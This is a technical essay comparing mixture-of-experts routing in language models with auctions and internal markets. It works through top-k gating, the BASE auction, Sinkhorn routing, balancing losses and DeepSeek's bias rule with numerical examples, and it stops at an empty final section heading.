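# Mixture-of-experts routing compared with internal markets of bidding subagents

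## What a router does and what an internal market is

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and run only a few of them on any given input. In a large language model, the inputs to such a layer are tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as vectors. A small learned function, the router, scores every expert for each token, and the experts with the highest scores process it. An auction is similar in outline, with bidders in place of experts and bids in place of scores. A separate literature models minds as internal markets, in which subagents (parts of a mind with aims or a stake of their own) gain influence by bidding, paying and earning. The resemblance raises the question of whether the router is running an internal market.

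Jacobs and colleagues proposed experts with a gating network in 1991, but every expert ran on every input, so each added expert added computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) showed how to add experts at scale without a matching increase in computation, by running only the few top-scoring ones. The design is now routine, and *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen or so open models that use it. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, selects eight of 256 experts for each token in a layer, so about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time.

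### One token through the layer

Let x be the vector of one token. The router holds a vector wᵢ of the same length for each expert i. The affinity score of expert i for this token is the inner product of x and wᵢ, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

$$h_i = w_i \cdot x$$

A softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{h_j}}$$

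The layer keeps the k experts with the highest values (call this set T), runs only those, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from the token. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) gives this version, and *RouterInterp* (2026) still presents it as the standard layer.

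For example, suppose a router with four experts and k = 2 receives a token with the vector (2, 1). Vectors in real models have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Expert | Router's vector for it | Affinity score | After softmax | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | yes |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | no |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | no |

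The layer's output is 0.64 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.24 times the output of expert 2. Experts 3 and 4 compute nothing for this token.

Models convert scores to gate weights in different ways. Shazeer and colleagues apply the softmax after selection, over the chosen experts only, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 in the example. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a third method, which passes each score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then rescales the chosen experts' results to sum to 1. This gives weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. All three methods pick experts 1 and 2. The rank of an expert's affinity score therefore determines whether the expert runs, while the score's size determines how much its output counts.

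Nobody labels tokens with the right expert, so the router has to learn from the model's overall prediction error. This works because the gate weight multiplies the expert's output, so a slightly larger weight makes the final prediction slightly better or worse. Gradient descent, the training procedure that nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the error, adjusts the router's vectors accordingly. *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) describes the effect for its own layer, where training raises an expert's affinity with a token if the expert lowers the error on it and reduces that affinity if the expert is unhelpful. An expert that did not run has no output for the error to depend on, so it learns nothing from the token.

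### Why tokens pile up on a few experts

At the start of training, the experts differ only by chance. If one expert happens to get a few more tokens than the others, it gets more training, becomes more useful, and receives higher scores, which bring it still more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues observed this loop and called it self-reinforcing. Later writers call the end state collapse.

They also measured the effect of omitting balancing in a language model with 256 experts, four active per word. Without balancing, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average number of tokens in a batch. Since the average expert in that model handles one word in 64, this single expert handled more than a quarter of all words. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 39.8. Versions with balancing had perplexities of 35.6 or 35.7, and their busiest expert received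 at most about one and a half times the average number of tokens. A balanced model with only 32 experts and similar computation per word reached 39.7, so without balancing, the other 224 experts provided almost no benefit.

Engineers have two reasons to want an even load, and Lewis and colleagues give both. First, the experts usually sit on different processors, and the layer cannot finish until the busiest processor does, so the rest stand idle. An overloaded processor can also run out of memory. Second, rarely used experts stay poorly trained. The hardware reason would hold even if all the experts were interchangeable, while the learning reason concerns whether the model benefits from having many of them.

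To even out the load, designers mostly add a penalty to the training objective or adjust the scores of crowded experts. The choice of method seems to matter less than whether the load is balanced at all. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained over 2,000 models and found that a wide range of balancing settings gave nearly the same quality, with the weakest setting they tried doing worst. But a balancing method can fail. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a very sparse setting, with 96 experts and one active per token, in which the score adjustments grew until they outweighed the router's own scores in the lower layers, and one expert then received nearly all the tokens.

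Balance can also come from the routing rule itself. Fedus and colleagues classify the rules using a table of affinity scores, one for each pair of token and expert. In token choice, each token goes to the k experts with the highest scores for that token. In expert choice, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, those with the highest scores for that expert. In global assignment, an algorithm searches for the matching with the highest total affinity that gives every expert its quota. Static routing needs no table, because a fixed function of the token picks the expert. Some designs have no separate router, such as the one in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

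"Choice" in these names is a figure of speech for the direction in which a program reads the table. Token choice dominates in practice. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, attributes this to language models producing text one token at a time, which fits badly with a rule that needs a whole batch of tokens before it can place any of them.

### The vocabulary of auctions

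In an auction, a bidder submits a bid, which is an offer to pay. The price is what the winner pays, which may differ from the bid. A bidder's payoff is the item's worth to that bidder minus the price if it wins, or zero if it loses and pays nothing. When auctions repeat, a bidder may also have wealth, a balance that carries over from one auction to the next and limits or weights its later bids.

The pricing rule changes how a sensible bidder behaves. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder that values the item at 10 gains nothing by winning with a bid of 10, so it bids less. If it expects the highest rival bid to be 7, it needs to bid only slightly more than 7. First-price bids therefore depend on both the item's value to the bidder and the bids it expects from rivals.

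In a second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Truthful bidding, which means bidding exactly what the item is worth to the bidder, is never worse than any alternative, whatever the rivals do. Let v be that worth and m the highest rival bid. A winning bidder pays m, so its payoff is v − m, and its own bid affects only whether it wins. Winning is profitable only when v is above m, and a bid of v wins in exactly those cases. A different bid changes the result only when m falls between that bid and v. The bidder then wins at a loss if it bid above v, or misses a gain if it bid below v.

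The argument holds only if the bidder knows what the item is worth to it, cares about its own payoff, and treats this auction as if it stood alone. A bidder with limited wealth who expects a better item tomorrow may benefit from bidding low today.

*MoB* (Vyas, 2025) replaces the router with such an auction. Each expert bids its cost of taking on a batch of data, which combines its current prediction error on the batch with a measure of how much earlier learning it has to protect. The lowest bid wins, and the rule sets the winner's payment at the second-lowest bid. On a small image task in which handwritten digits arrive two classes at a time, four experts averaged 88.8% accuracy, compared with 19.5% for a learned router and 46.2% for random assignment.

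This is weak support for auctions in language models because it comes from a single preprint on a toy problem. The order of the data also puts a learned router at a particular disadvantage, since the router loses its routing for earlier digits as it trains on later ones. The method has few features of a market. A fixed formula computes every bid, so experts cannot bid untruthfully, and the theorem about truthful bidding rules out behavior the formula already prevents. In the training procedure Vyas lists, the winner trains on the batch, and no payment changes any later bid.

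An ordinary top-k layer has even fewer of a market's parts. It has scores that rank candidates, and it has winners, but it has no visible price. An expert is not charged for a higher score; if anything, it gets a larger share of the output. People disagree about whether something else in the layer or its training fills the missing roles.

### Four answers

The first answer is that balanced routing is a market. Plain top-k involves no scarcity, because any number of tokens can go to the same expert. Once each expert has a quota, places become scarce, and each expert's places have a shadow price, which is the value of one more place. Some engineers already write in these terms. The code that Lewis and colleagues use for global assignment is an auction algorithm with bids and rising costs. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) models tokens as players in a congestion game and experts as the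 resources they share, and *PMR* (2026) has "congestion pricing" in its title.

On a second view, a mind can be a market, but only if the bidders have something at stake. In models of this kind, a subagent pays for the right to act and earns from the results, so one that bids badly becomes poor and loses influence. A router may send fewer tokens to an expert whose outputs are useless, but it is far from obvious that this is a loss for the expert itself. On this view, an auction algorithm inside a router doesn't create a market of minds, any more than it would if a shipping company used it to match parcels to vans.

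The third answer, by contrast, is that any network trained by gradient descent is a market, with or without a router. Training computes, for each component, how much the final error would change if the component's output changed slightly. This can be read as the value of a little more of that output, which is very close to a shadow price, and training moves every component toward what is worth more. But the claim is too broad. If it is right, a router is part of a market only in the sense that every other layer is, and the similarity between picking experts and picking auction winners is irrelevant.

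According to the fourth view, routing is only load allocation, which spreads work over processors and produces some specialisation as a by-product. Lewis and colleagues also provide evidence for this view. They found that many assignments of tokens to experts seemed to depend on very local features of the text. One expert's most frequent preceding words were "year", "years", "billion", "million" and "tonnes"; another's were forms of the verb "to be". They concluded that the model assigns experts mainly on "fairly superficial signals", though for many other experts the assignment depends on longer context and is harder to interpret. Their model dates from 2021 and sends each token to a single expert, so it cannot settle the question for current systems, but sorting tokens by the preceding word looks more like load allocation than a market.

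## The case that routing is an auction: linear-assignment routing

The model behind that evidence is also the best argument for the opposite view. Lewis and colleagues built it around a BASE (balanced assignment of sparse experts) layer, which assigns tokens by auction during training. Experts bid for tokens, the highest bid wins, and prices rise until every token has exactly one expert. The underlying mathematics had an economic interpretation decades before the layer was written.

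### The assignment problem

Suppose a batch holds T tokens and the layer has E experts, each with a quota of q = T/E tokens. Let aₑₜ be the affinity score of expert e for token t, and let zₑₜ be 1 if token t goes to expert e and 0 if it does not. The BASE layer looks for the assignment with the highest total affinity:

$$\max_{z} \sum_{e}\sum_{t} a_{et}\, z_{et} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e} z_{et} = 1 \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_{t} z_{et} = q \text{ for every } e$$

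The first condition sends every token to exactly one expert, and the second fills every expert's quota. Without the second, this is ordinary top-1 routing.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, gives a more general form of the same problem, with several experts per token and a separate capacity for each expert. It notes that the formula describes the principle of expert-choice routing, but that the router need not run a solver. BASE is unusual in that it does run a solver.

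If z may take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Allowing fractions doesn't change the optimal value here, because some optimal solution never splits a token between experts. The change is useful because every linear program has a companion problem, the dual, whose variables are prices.

### Prices that clear the market

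In the dual, each token t has a price pₜ. Subtracting the price from an expert's affinity leaves that expert's surplus on the token, aₑₜ − pₜ. Let Sₑ(p) be the sum of expert e's q largest surpluses at the prices p. The dual problem is to find the prices that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{p} \; \sum_{t} p_t + \sum_{e} S_e(p)$$

For any prices, the total affinity of a balanced assignment is at most the dual sum. Each token goes to exactly one expert, so the total affinity equals the sum of all the prices plus the surpluses the experts have on the tokens they receive. Each expert receives q tokens, so its surpluses on them add up to at most Sₑ(p), the sum of its q largest surpluses.

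Suppose that at some prices every expert holds the q tokens with its largest surpluses. The two quantities are then equal, so the assignment has the highest possible total and the prices solve the dual. These prices also clear the market, meaning that if every expert chose the q tokens with its largest surpluses, each token would be chosen by exactly one expert, apart from ties.

Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, gives this proof for the case where each bidder gets one object. He calls the result an economic equilibrium because no bidder has an incentive to switch. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had already derived the same prices from bargaining theory. In their 1971 assignment game, each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. The solutions of the dual are exactly the divisions of the gains from trade that no group of buyers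 and sellers could improve on by trading among themselves.

The view that balanced routing is a market therefore need not depend on bidding. The Hungarian method of 1955, for example, solves the assignment problem without bids, and supporting prices exist for the best assignment whichever algorithm finds it. On this reading, scarcity makes the layer a market, and the auction only makes the prices explicit.

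### How the auction runs

Bertsekas proposed the auction algorithm in 1979. Lewis and colleagues chose it over the Hungarian method because it is easier to run in parallel on GPUs, and they adapted it so that each bidder can win a quota of tokens.

1. Every token's price starts at zero.
2. The program subtracts the prices from each expert's affinities and ranks the tokens by what is left.
3. Each expert bids on its top q tokens. The bid is the gap between that token's surplus and the surplus of the token ranked q + 1, plus a small constant ε.
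4. The highest bidder for a token holds it for now, and the token's price goes up by the winning bid.
5. In the next round, an expert bids only ε on each token it already holds, so any larger bid from a rival takes the token away.
6. The rounds stop when every token has a bid.

The auction stops when every token has a bid. Each of the E experts places q bids, and there are E × q tokens, so every token then has exactly one bid and demand equals supply.

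The gap in step 3 is the most an expert could add to the price before the token ranked q + 1 became a better buy. The constant ε prevents a deadlock. Bertsekas gives the example of three bidders and three objects, where two objects are worth the same amount C to everyone and the third is worth nothing. The gap between the best and second-best object is zero, so bids without ε don't raise the prices, and the bidders take the two good objects from each other forever. With ε, the prices rise until the worthless object becomes acceptable. This can take about C/ε rounds, which Bertsekas calls a price war. With n bidders, the final total can also fall short of the best possible total by up to nε. The BASE code cuts price wars short by switching to a greedy rule after 100 rounds.

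### An example with four tokens

Take two experts, A and B, with a quota of two tokens each and these affinities:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Expert B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Greedy routing sends all four tokens to A and leaves B unused, for a total affinity of 2.6. The auction takes three rounds. The table omits ε wherever it appears next to a larger number.

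| Round | Expert | Surplus on tokens 1, 2, 3, 4 | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.2 on token 1; 0.1 on token 2 |
| 1 | B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.55, 0.15 | 0.2 on token 2; 0.25 on token 3 |
| 2 | A | 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.2 | ε on token 1; 0.15 on token 2 |
| 2 | B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 | ε on token 2; ε on token 3 |
| 3 | A | 0.7, 0.45, 0.45, 0.2 | ε on token 1; ε on token 2 |
| 3 | B | 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.15 | ε on token 3; 3ε on token 4 |

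The prices and holders after each round are:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.2 (A) | 0.2 (B) | 0.25 (B) | 0 (nobody) |
| After round 2 | 0.2 (A) | 0.35 (A) | 0.25 (B) | 0 (nobody) |
| After round 3 | 0.2 (A) | 0.35 (A) | 0.25 (B) | 0 (B) |

In round 1, A's third-best token is token 3, with a surplus of 0.7, so A bids 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 on token 1 and 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 on token 2. B's third-best is token 1, with a surplus of 0.3, so B bids 0.2 on token 2 and 0.25 on token 3. B wins token 2, even though A's affinity for it is higher (0.8 against 0.5), because A has a good fallback in token 3 and B has only a poor one in token 1.

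In round 2, token 3 costs 0.25, so A's surplus on this fallback drops to 0.45 and the gap between it and A's surplus on token 2 widens to 0.15. A therefore bids 0.15 for token 2, which beats B's bid of ε, and the token's price rises to 0.35.

B now needs a second token. Ignoring ε, its surplus on token 2 at the new price is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, the same as its surplus on token 4, which is free. But token 2 has had two winning bids, and each added an ε, so its price is slightly above 0.35 and B bids on token 4 instead. Each token now has one bidder, and the auction ends with tokens 1 and 2 at A and tokens 3 and 4 at B. The total affinity is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.55 + 0.15 = 2.4.

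The dual value is also 2.4, so no balanced assignment does better. It is the sum of the prices (0.8), A's two largest surpluses (0.7 + 0.45 = 1.15) and B's two largest (0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45). The balanced assignment's total affinity is 0.2 lower than the greedy result's.

In the example, giving A three places and B one would raise the best total by 0.15, to 2.55, while giving A one and B three would lower it by 0.3, to 2.1. The shadow price of a place is therefore between 0.15 and 0.3 higher at A than at B. If we subtract any number inside that range from all of A's affinities and then send each token to the expert with the higher remaining score, we get the same assignment as the auction without putting a price on any token.

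I think this is the most persuasive part of the case. In a plain top-k layer, token 2's assignment depends only on its own affinities. In the auction, token 2 went to B in one round and to A in the next, with the same affinities, because the price of another token had changed. Prices in an economy also respond to scarcity elsewhere.

### What the experiments found

Lewis and colleagues trained BASE and two other sparse models for about two and a half days each on 128 GPUs, then compared their perplexity. BASE had 44.4 billion parameters and a single large expert layer halfway up the network. The other two, Sparsely Gated MoE and Switch, each had 52.5 billion parameters and an expert layer in every second block. Sparsely Gated MoE was a version of Shazeer and colleagues' layer that sent each token to two experts, while Switch was a simplified design that sent each token to one. Both balanced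 the load across experts with a penalty in the training objective. BASE did about as well as Sparsely Gated MoE and better than Switch.

It was also fast:

| Model | Tokens per second in training |
|---|---|
| Dense model, 1.5 billion parameters | 600,000 |
| BASE, one expert layer | 545,000 |
| BASE, two expert layers | 475,000 |
| Switch | 469,000 |
| Sparsely Gated MoE | 292,000 |

Lewis and colleagues attribute this speed to reduced communication between processors, so the auction does not explain it. With a second expert layer, most of the lead over Switch disappears. A fairer test of the routing method is their comparison with a Sparsely Gated MoE that also had one large expert layer in the middle. BASE did better there, although Sparsely Gated MoE works best when its expert layers alternate with ordinary ones. With only 8 GPUs, BASE just matched the dense model. The results show that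 an auction can replace a balancing penalty without loss of quality, but not that bidding improves a model.

Each processor also ran its own auction, because a single auction over every token on every processor would have taken too many computing resources. With two sequences of 1,024 tokens per processor and 128 experts, each auction placed 2,048 tokens, 16 with each expert. The same expert could have quite different prices in two auctions running at the same time.

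### Sinkhorn routing, the smoothed version

Later work mostly kept the assignment problem and dropped the bids. Sinkhorn routing treats the problem as one of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest cost. It lets a token divide into shares. If Πₑₜ is the share of token t that goes to expert e, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\Pi} \; \sum_{e,t} a_{et}\,\Pi_{et} \; - \; \xi \sum_{e,t} \Pi_{et} \log \Pi_{et}$$

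with the same two conditions as before: each token's shares sum to 1, and each expert's shares sum to q. The second term favours spreading a token over several experts, and the number ξ sets how strongly.

To solve the assignment, the program starts from a table of the numbers exp(aₑₜ/ξ), rescales each token's entries to sum to 1, rescales each expert's entries to sum to q, and repeats until both conditions nearly hold. Each token and each expert has a rescaling factor that corresponds to its price.

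In the four-token example with ξ = 0.1, expert A receives shares of 0.97, 0.63, 0.28 and 0.12, which sum to 2. The expert prices effectively lower A's affinities by about 0.25 relative to B's, which is within the range of 0.15 to 0.3 that the exact problem allows. With ξ = 0.02, the shares are 1.00, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, almost the same as the auction's assignment.

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, replaced the BASE auction with Sinkhorn routing and sent each token to the expert with its largest share. They report that this added 1% to 3% to the running time of Switch. They made the change because, they say, the auction "must be run on CPU" and becomes a bottleneck in models with many expert layers. This seems to conflict with the account of Lewis and colleagues, who picked the auction for its speed on GPUs and whose code computes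 all the experts' bids at once. Across 168 models, including ordinary dense ones, Sinkhorn routing beat both a router trained by reinforcement learning and a fixed rule that picks the expert from the token's ID. So an even load alone does not account for the gain, and it matters which expert each token goes to.

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts* (2021) develops a random version. Drawing an expert with softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the scores and taking the highest, and the paper adds the quotas to that maximisation. This supports the market view in one respect, because unbalanced routing is then the same problem without quotas, where no expert is scarce and every price is zero.

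In most Sinkhorn routers, prices affect selection only. *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the transport shares pick the experts and a plain softmax of the original scores sets the gate weights. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts*, use the shares for both. They also run Sinkhorn on only 0.1% to 1% of training steps and leave the rest to ordinary softmax routing, since the router's vectors learn nothing from the transport step. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the results were:

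| Routing in training | Test perplexity | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 35.55 | none |
| Balancing penalty | 34.95 | 2.0% |
| Sinkhorn throughout | 35.32 | 72.5% |
| Occasional Sinkhorn, with added noise | 34.37 | 0.6% |

The differences are small and do not change smoothly with the share of steps that use Sinkhorn routing. Perplexity was 34.52 at 10%, 35.19 at 3% and 34.56 at 1%, so some of the gain may be chance. If the result holds, though, it weakens the market view. The layer does better when it balances supply and demand once in a thousand steps than when it does so at every step, so it hardly depends on the market to place its tokens.

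### Where the resemblance gives out

*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) compared the BASE auction with Sinkhorn routing, a balancing penalty and a method that adjusts a bias on each expert. It used 98 small models, trained on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts to show whether experts specialised by language. The auction gave the most even load, as it is designed to, but the differences between methods were minor, which suggests that bidding does little that other balancing methods do not. The number of sequences over which a method balanced the load mattered far more. Balancing within one sequence forces closely related tokens onto different experts, while balancing over many sequences leaves room to specialise. A defender of the market view can reply that all four methods may be finding the same shadow prices, but that would mean the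 prices can be found without bids.

The bids contain no information from the experts. The BASE code multiplies token vectors by the router's vectors, runs the auction on the resulting table, and only then runs the expert networks. Replacing every expert with random numbers would leave that batch's bids unchanged. Vyas presents MoB as the first use of auctions for expert routing, as far as Vyas knows, and cites the BASE paper only as work on load balancing. BASE used an auction four years earlier, but its bids don't include the expert's own prediction error, as MoB's do.

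Even the size of a BASE bid is set for computational convenience. Bertsekas notes that a bidder could raise the price by less and still end up with its best object, but that larger increases finish the auction sooner. A buyer spending its own money would prefer the smaller increase. Calling something a bidder also doesn't imply that it is an agent. *TAOT* (2026) describes a system that copies busy experts into spare memory slots during training, using an auction in which the slots bid for groups of tokens held on different processors.

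A winning expert also doesn't pay the price, which affects only where the token goes. Expert A wins token 2 at a price of 0.35, but BASE computes the gate weight from the original affinity of 0.8. The result is 0.69, the same as it would be at a price of zero.

The code resets the prices to zero at the start of every call, so they don't carry over between batches. TAOT does the same. For a series of similar problems, Bertsekas instead recommends starting each problem with the final prices from the previous one, "often with impressive computational savings". BASE would have little to carry over because its prices belong to tokens, and the next batch contains different tokens. For a price to last across batches, it would have to belong to an expert.

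The most serious limit is that the auction runs only in training. Suppose token 3's affinity for A were 1.2 instead of 0.7. The best balanced assignment would then give A tokens 1 and 3, and token 2 would go to B. Token 2's expert therefore depends on token 3, which comes later in the text and is supposed to be predicted by the model. Clark and colleagues suspect that large models learn to exploit this leak. Their training became unstable at larger scales until they shuffled tokens across processors, which makes the leak harder to exploit, though they say the explanation still needs confirmation.

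To avoid the leak, Lewis and colleagues drop the auction after training and send each token to its highest-scoring expert. In the example, A then processes all four tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also switch balancing off, and they prove that it cannot work on one token at a time because equal loads would split the token evenly among all the experts, whatever its scores.

The auction shapes the router's scores during training, but the finished model routes by those scores alone, with no quotas or prices. A defender can answer that the auction has served its purpose by then, because it decided which tokens each expert learned from. This answer has some merit, since Lewis and colleagues found that greedy routing after training spread tokens reasonably evenly without a balancing penalty, although less evenly than the top choices of models trained with one.

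## The case that routing runs on prices: balancing losses and expert biases

BASE attaches its prices to tokens and discards them after every batch. Widely used balancing methods put prices on experts instead, through either a penalty in the training objective or a bias that the router adds to each expert's score. Neither method involves bids, but the argument for calling them markets is that both make a crowded expert less likely to be selected until demand for it falls, as a price would.

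### The auxiliary loss as a charge on busy experts

The older method adds a term called the auxiliary balancing loss to the training objective. Suppose a layer has E experts. Let fᵢ be the share of a batch's selections that go to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability that the router's softmax gives that expert over the batch. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form:

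$$L_{\text{aux}} = \alpha E \sum_{i} f_i P_i$$

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. When loads and probabilities are even, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/E, so the penalty equals α. If one expert takes nearly all the tokens and nearly all the probability, the penalty approaches αE.

The charge appears in the gradient. A load fᵢ is a count, which a tiny change in a score almost never alters, so training treats it as a constant and can lower the loss only through the probabilities. Each unit of Pᵢ costs αEfᵢ, so probability on an expert with twice the load costs twice as much. For one token t in a batch of T tokens, with probability pₜᵢ for expert i, the derivative with respect to the affinity score hₜᵢ is

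$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial h_{ti}} = \frac{\alpha E}{T}\, p_{ti} \Big( f_i - \sum_j p_{tj} f_j \Big)$$

The sum inside the brackets is the experts' average load, weighted by the token's probabilities. Training lowers the token's scores for experts that are busier than this average and raises its scores for the others.

In the four-token example from the auction, greedy routing gives all four tokens to expert A. The charge on A is then 2α per unit of probability and the charge on B is zero, so training pushes A's scores down and B's up. Once each expert has two tokens, both charges equal α, the bracket is zero, and the push stops.

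The auxiliary loss is closer to a congestion tax than to a market-clearing price, because a clearing price persists after the market clears, but the loss's charges differ between experts only while their loads differ. The balanced assignment in the example needs a lasting gap of 0.15 to 0.3 between the two experts. Either the router learns that gap in its own vectors, where it can't be distinguished from affinity, or the loads stay uneven enough to maintain the charge.

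The balancing loss still pushes towards balance when every Pᵢ is 1/E, although *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) concludes that it does not. The paper bases this on the fact that the loss then has the same value whatever the loads are, but the gradient still depends on the loads. The derivative with respect to Pᵢ is the charge αEfᵢ, which is higher for a busy expert than for an idle one.

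*$\phi$-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) uses a penalty that multiplies each expert's average probability by a dual variable, which it calls the expert's price. The price rises with overuse. It is computed from a running average over batches, so one unusual batch doesn't change it much.

All these penalties reach the router through the same gradient as the prediction error. Li points out that the model may need uneven specialisation while the hardware needs an even load, and that a large α lets load balancing interfere with learning the language.

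### DeepSeek's bias rule

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the price out of the gradient. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) gives each expert a bias and adjusts it after every batch:

1. Set every expert's bias to zero.
2. Send each token to the k experts with the highest affinity score plus bias.
3. Update the network as usual, treating the biases as constants.
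4. Lower the bias of every expert that received more than the average load by a small fixed amount u, and raise the bias of every expert that received less by u.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next batch.

An expert's price is its bias with the sign reversed. In the example, A's affinity exceeds B's by 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 on tokens 1 to 4. With u = 0.05 and the same four tokens in every batch, the rule runs as follows:

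| | Bias of A | Bias of B | Tokens at A | Tokens at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| After one update | −0.05 | 0.05 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| After two updates | −0.10 | 0.10 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |

The first update creates a gap of 0.1, enough to move token 4. The second widens the gap to 0.2, which moves token 3. The loads are now even, so the biases stop changing but keep their values. The resulting assignment is the same as the auction's, and the gap is within the range that supports it.

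In the nineteenth century, Léon Walras described a similar procedure for whole economies, in which prices rise for goods in excess demand and fall for goods in excess supply until supply matches demand. In his account, nobody trades until then, whereas a mixture-of-experts layer routes and learns from every batch, including the early ones, when prices are still far from equilibrium.

The bias affects only which experts run. It receives no gradient and doesn't enter the gate weights, as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains. Token 3 goes to B because its adjusted score for B is 0.65, but the gate weight still comes from the original 0.55. The layer in that paper has no capacity limit, so an overloaded expert processes every token routed to it, and the higher price affects only later batches. Li and colleagues describe how some systems add rationing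 by capping each expert's load, commonly at twice the average, with any overflow going to the next-best expert or skipping the layer.

### The derivation from the assignment problem

Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, derive DeepSeek's rule from the assignment problem that BASE solves by auction. They allow k experts per token, so with T tokens each expert's quota is q = kT/E. Write aₜᵢ for the affinities and xₜᵢ for the assignments, which are again 0 or 1. Attaching a bias bᵢ to each quota gives a function known as the Lagrangian:

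$$\Lambda(x, b) = \sum_{t,i} (a_{ti} + b_i)\, x_{ti} - q \sum_i b_i$$

For fixed biases, the assignment that makes this largest sends each token to the k experts with the highest aₜᵢ + bᵢ. This is step 2 of DeepSeek's rule. The resulting value is never below the best balanced total, so the biases should make it as small as possible. Its derivative with respect to bᵢ is the expert's load minus its quota, and a step in the opposite direction is

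$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \varepsilon_i\, (q - \text{load}_i)$$

If εᵢ is u divided by the size of the imbalance, every step has length u, which gives step 4. A primal-dual method alternates between updating the assignment and updating the prices, normally many times on the same problem. DeepSeek's version does each update once per batch, because a loop inside every expert layer would slow training too much. In the example, the Lagrangian falls from 2.6 to 2.45 and then to 2.4, which is the best balanced total.

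*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that any optimal set of expert biases supports every best balanced assignment, as is also true of BASE's token prices. Adding the same number to every bias doesn't change the routing, so only relative biases matter, just as only relative prices matter in an economy.

This derivation is the best evidence for the pricing view because it shows that the number DeepSeek's rule adjusts is an estimate of a shadow price, even though the engineers didn't need a theory of markets to write the rule.

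### Guarantees and their assumptions

Han and Zhong first suppose that the affinity scores stay the same from batch to batch. Each expert is overloaded, exactly balanced or underloaded, and under DeepSeek's rule tokens then move only from experts in a busier category to experts in a less busy one. If no expert changes category between two batches, the Lagrangian falls whenever any expert is out of balance. If u is small enough, every expert's load eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of its quota and stays there.

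If the condition on u isn't met, the loads may never settle. With u = 0.2 in the example, the first update opens a gap of 0.4 and moves tokens 2, 3 and 4 to B. The next update reverses the first and puts all four tokens back on A, so the loads alternate between these two patterns forever.

To rule this out, Han and Zhong require u to be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' score gaps, for any pair of experts. Their own experiments are far from meeting this condition. Each batch has about 262,000 tokens, and with scores between 0 and 1, each token's gap between two given experts lies between −1 and 1. At least two of these gaps must be within about 0.000008 of each other, so u would have to be below 0.000004. DeepSeek's usual value of 0.001 is more than 250 times larger. The theorem explains why the rule tends towards balance, but it doesn't cover the step size in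 use.

A second analysis treats the scores as random, with each token's scores drawn independently from fixed distributions, one per expert. On average, the rule's regret (its accumulated excess loss over the best fixed biases) then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of batches. But this bound assumes a step that is proportional to the imbalance and shrinks as u/n at batch n. Han and Zhong changed the step because DeepSeek's own was too complicated to analyse with random scores.

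They support the assumption of fixed distributions with training measurements showing that the spread of scores stayed fairly stable, and they acknowledge that assuming independence is a simplification. They also assume that the biases differ from each other by less than the full range of the scores. This held in their models, but in Sigma-MoE-Tiny the biases outgrew the scores.

### Training tests

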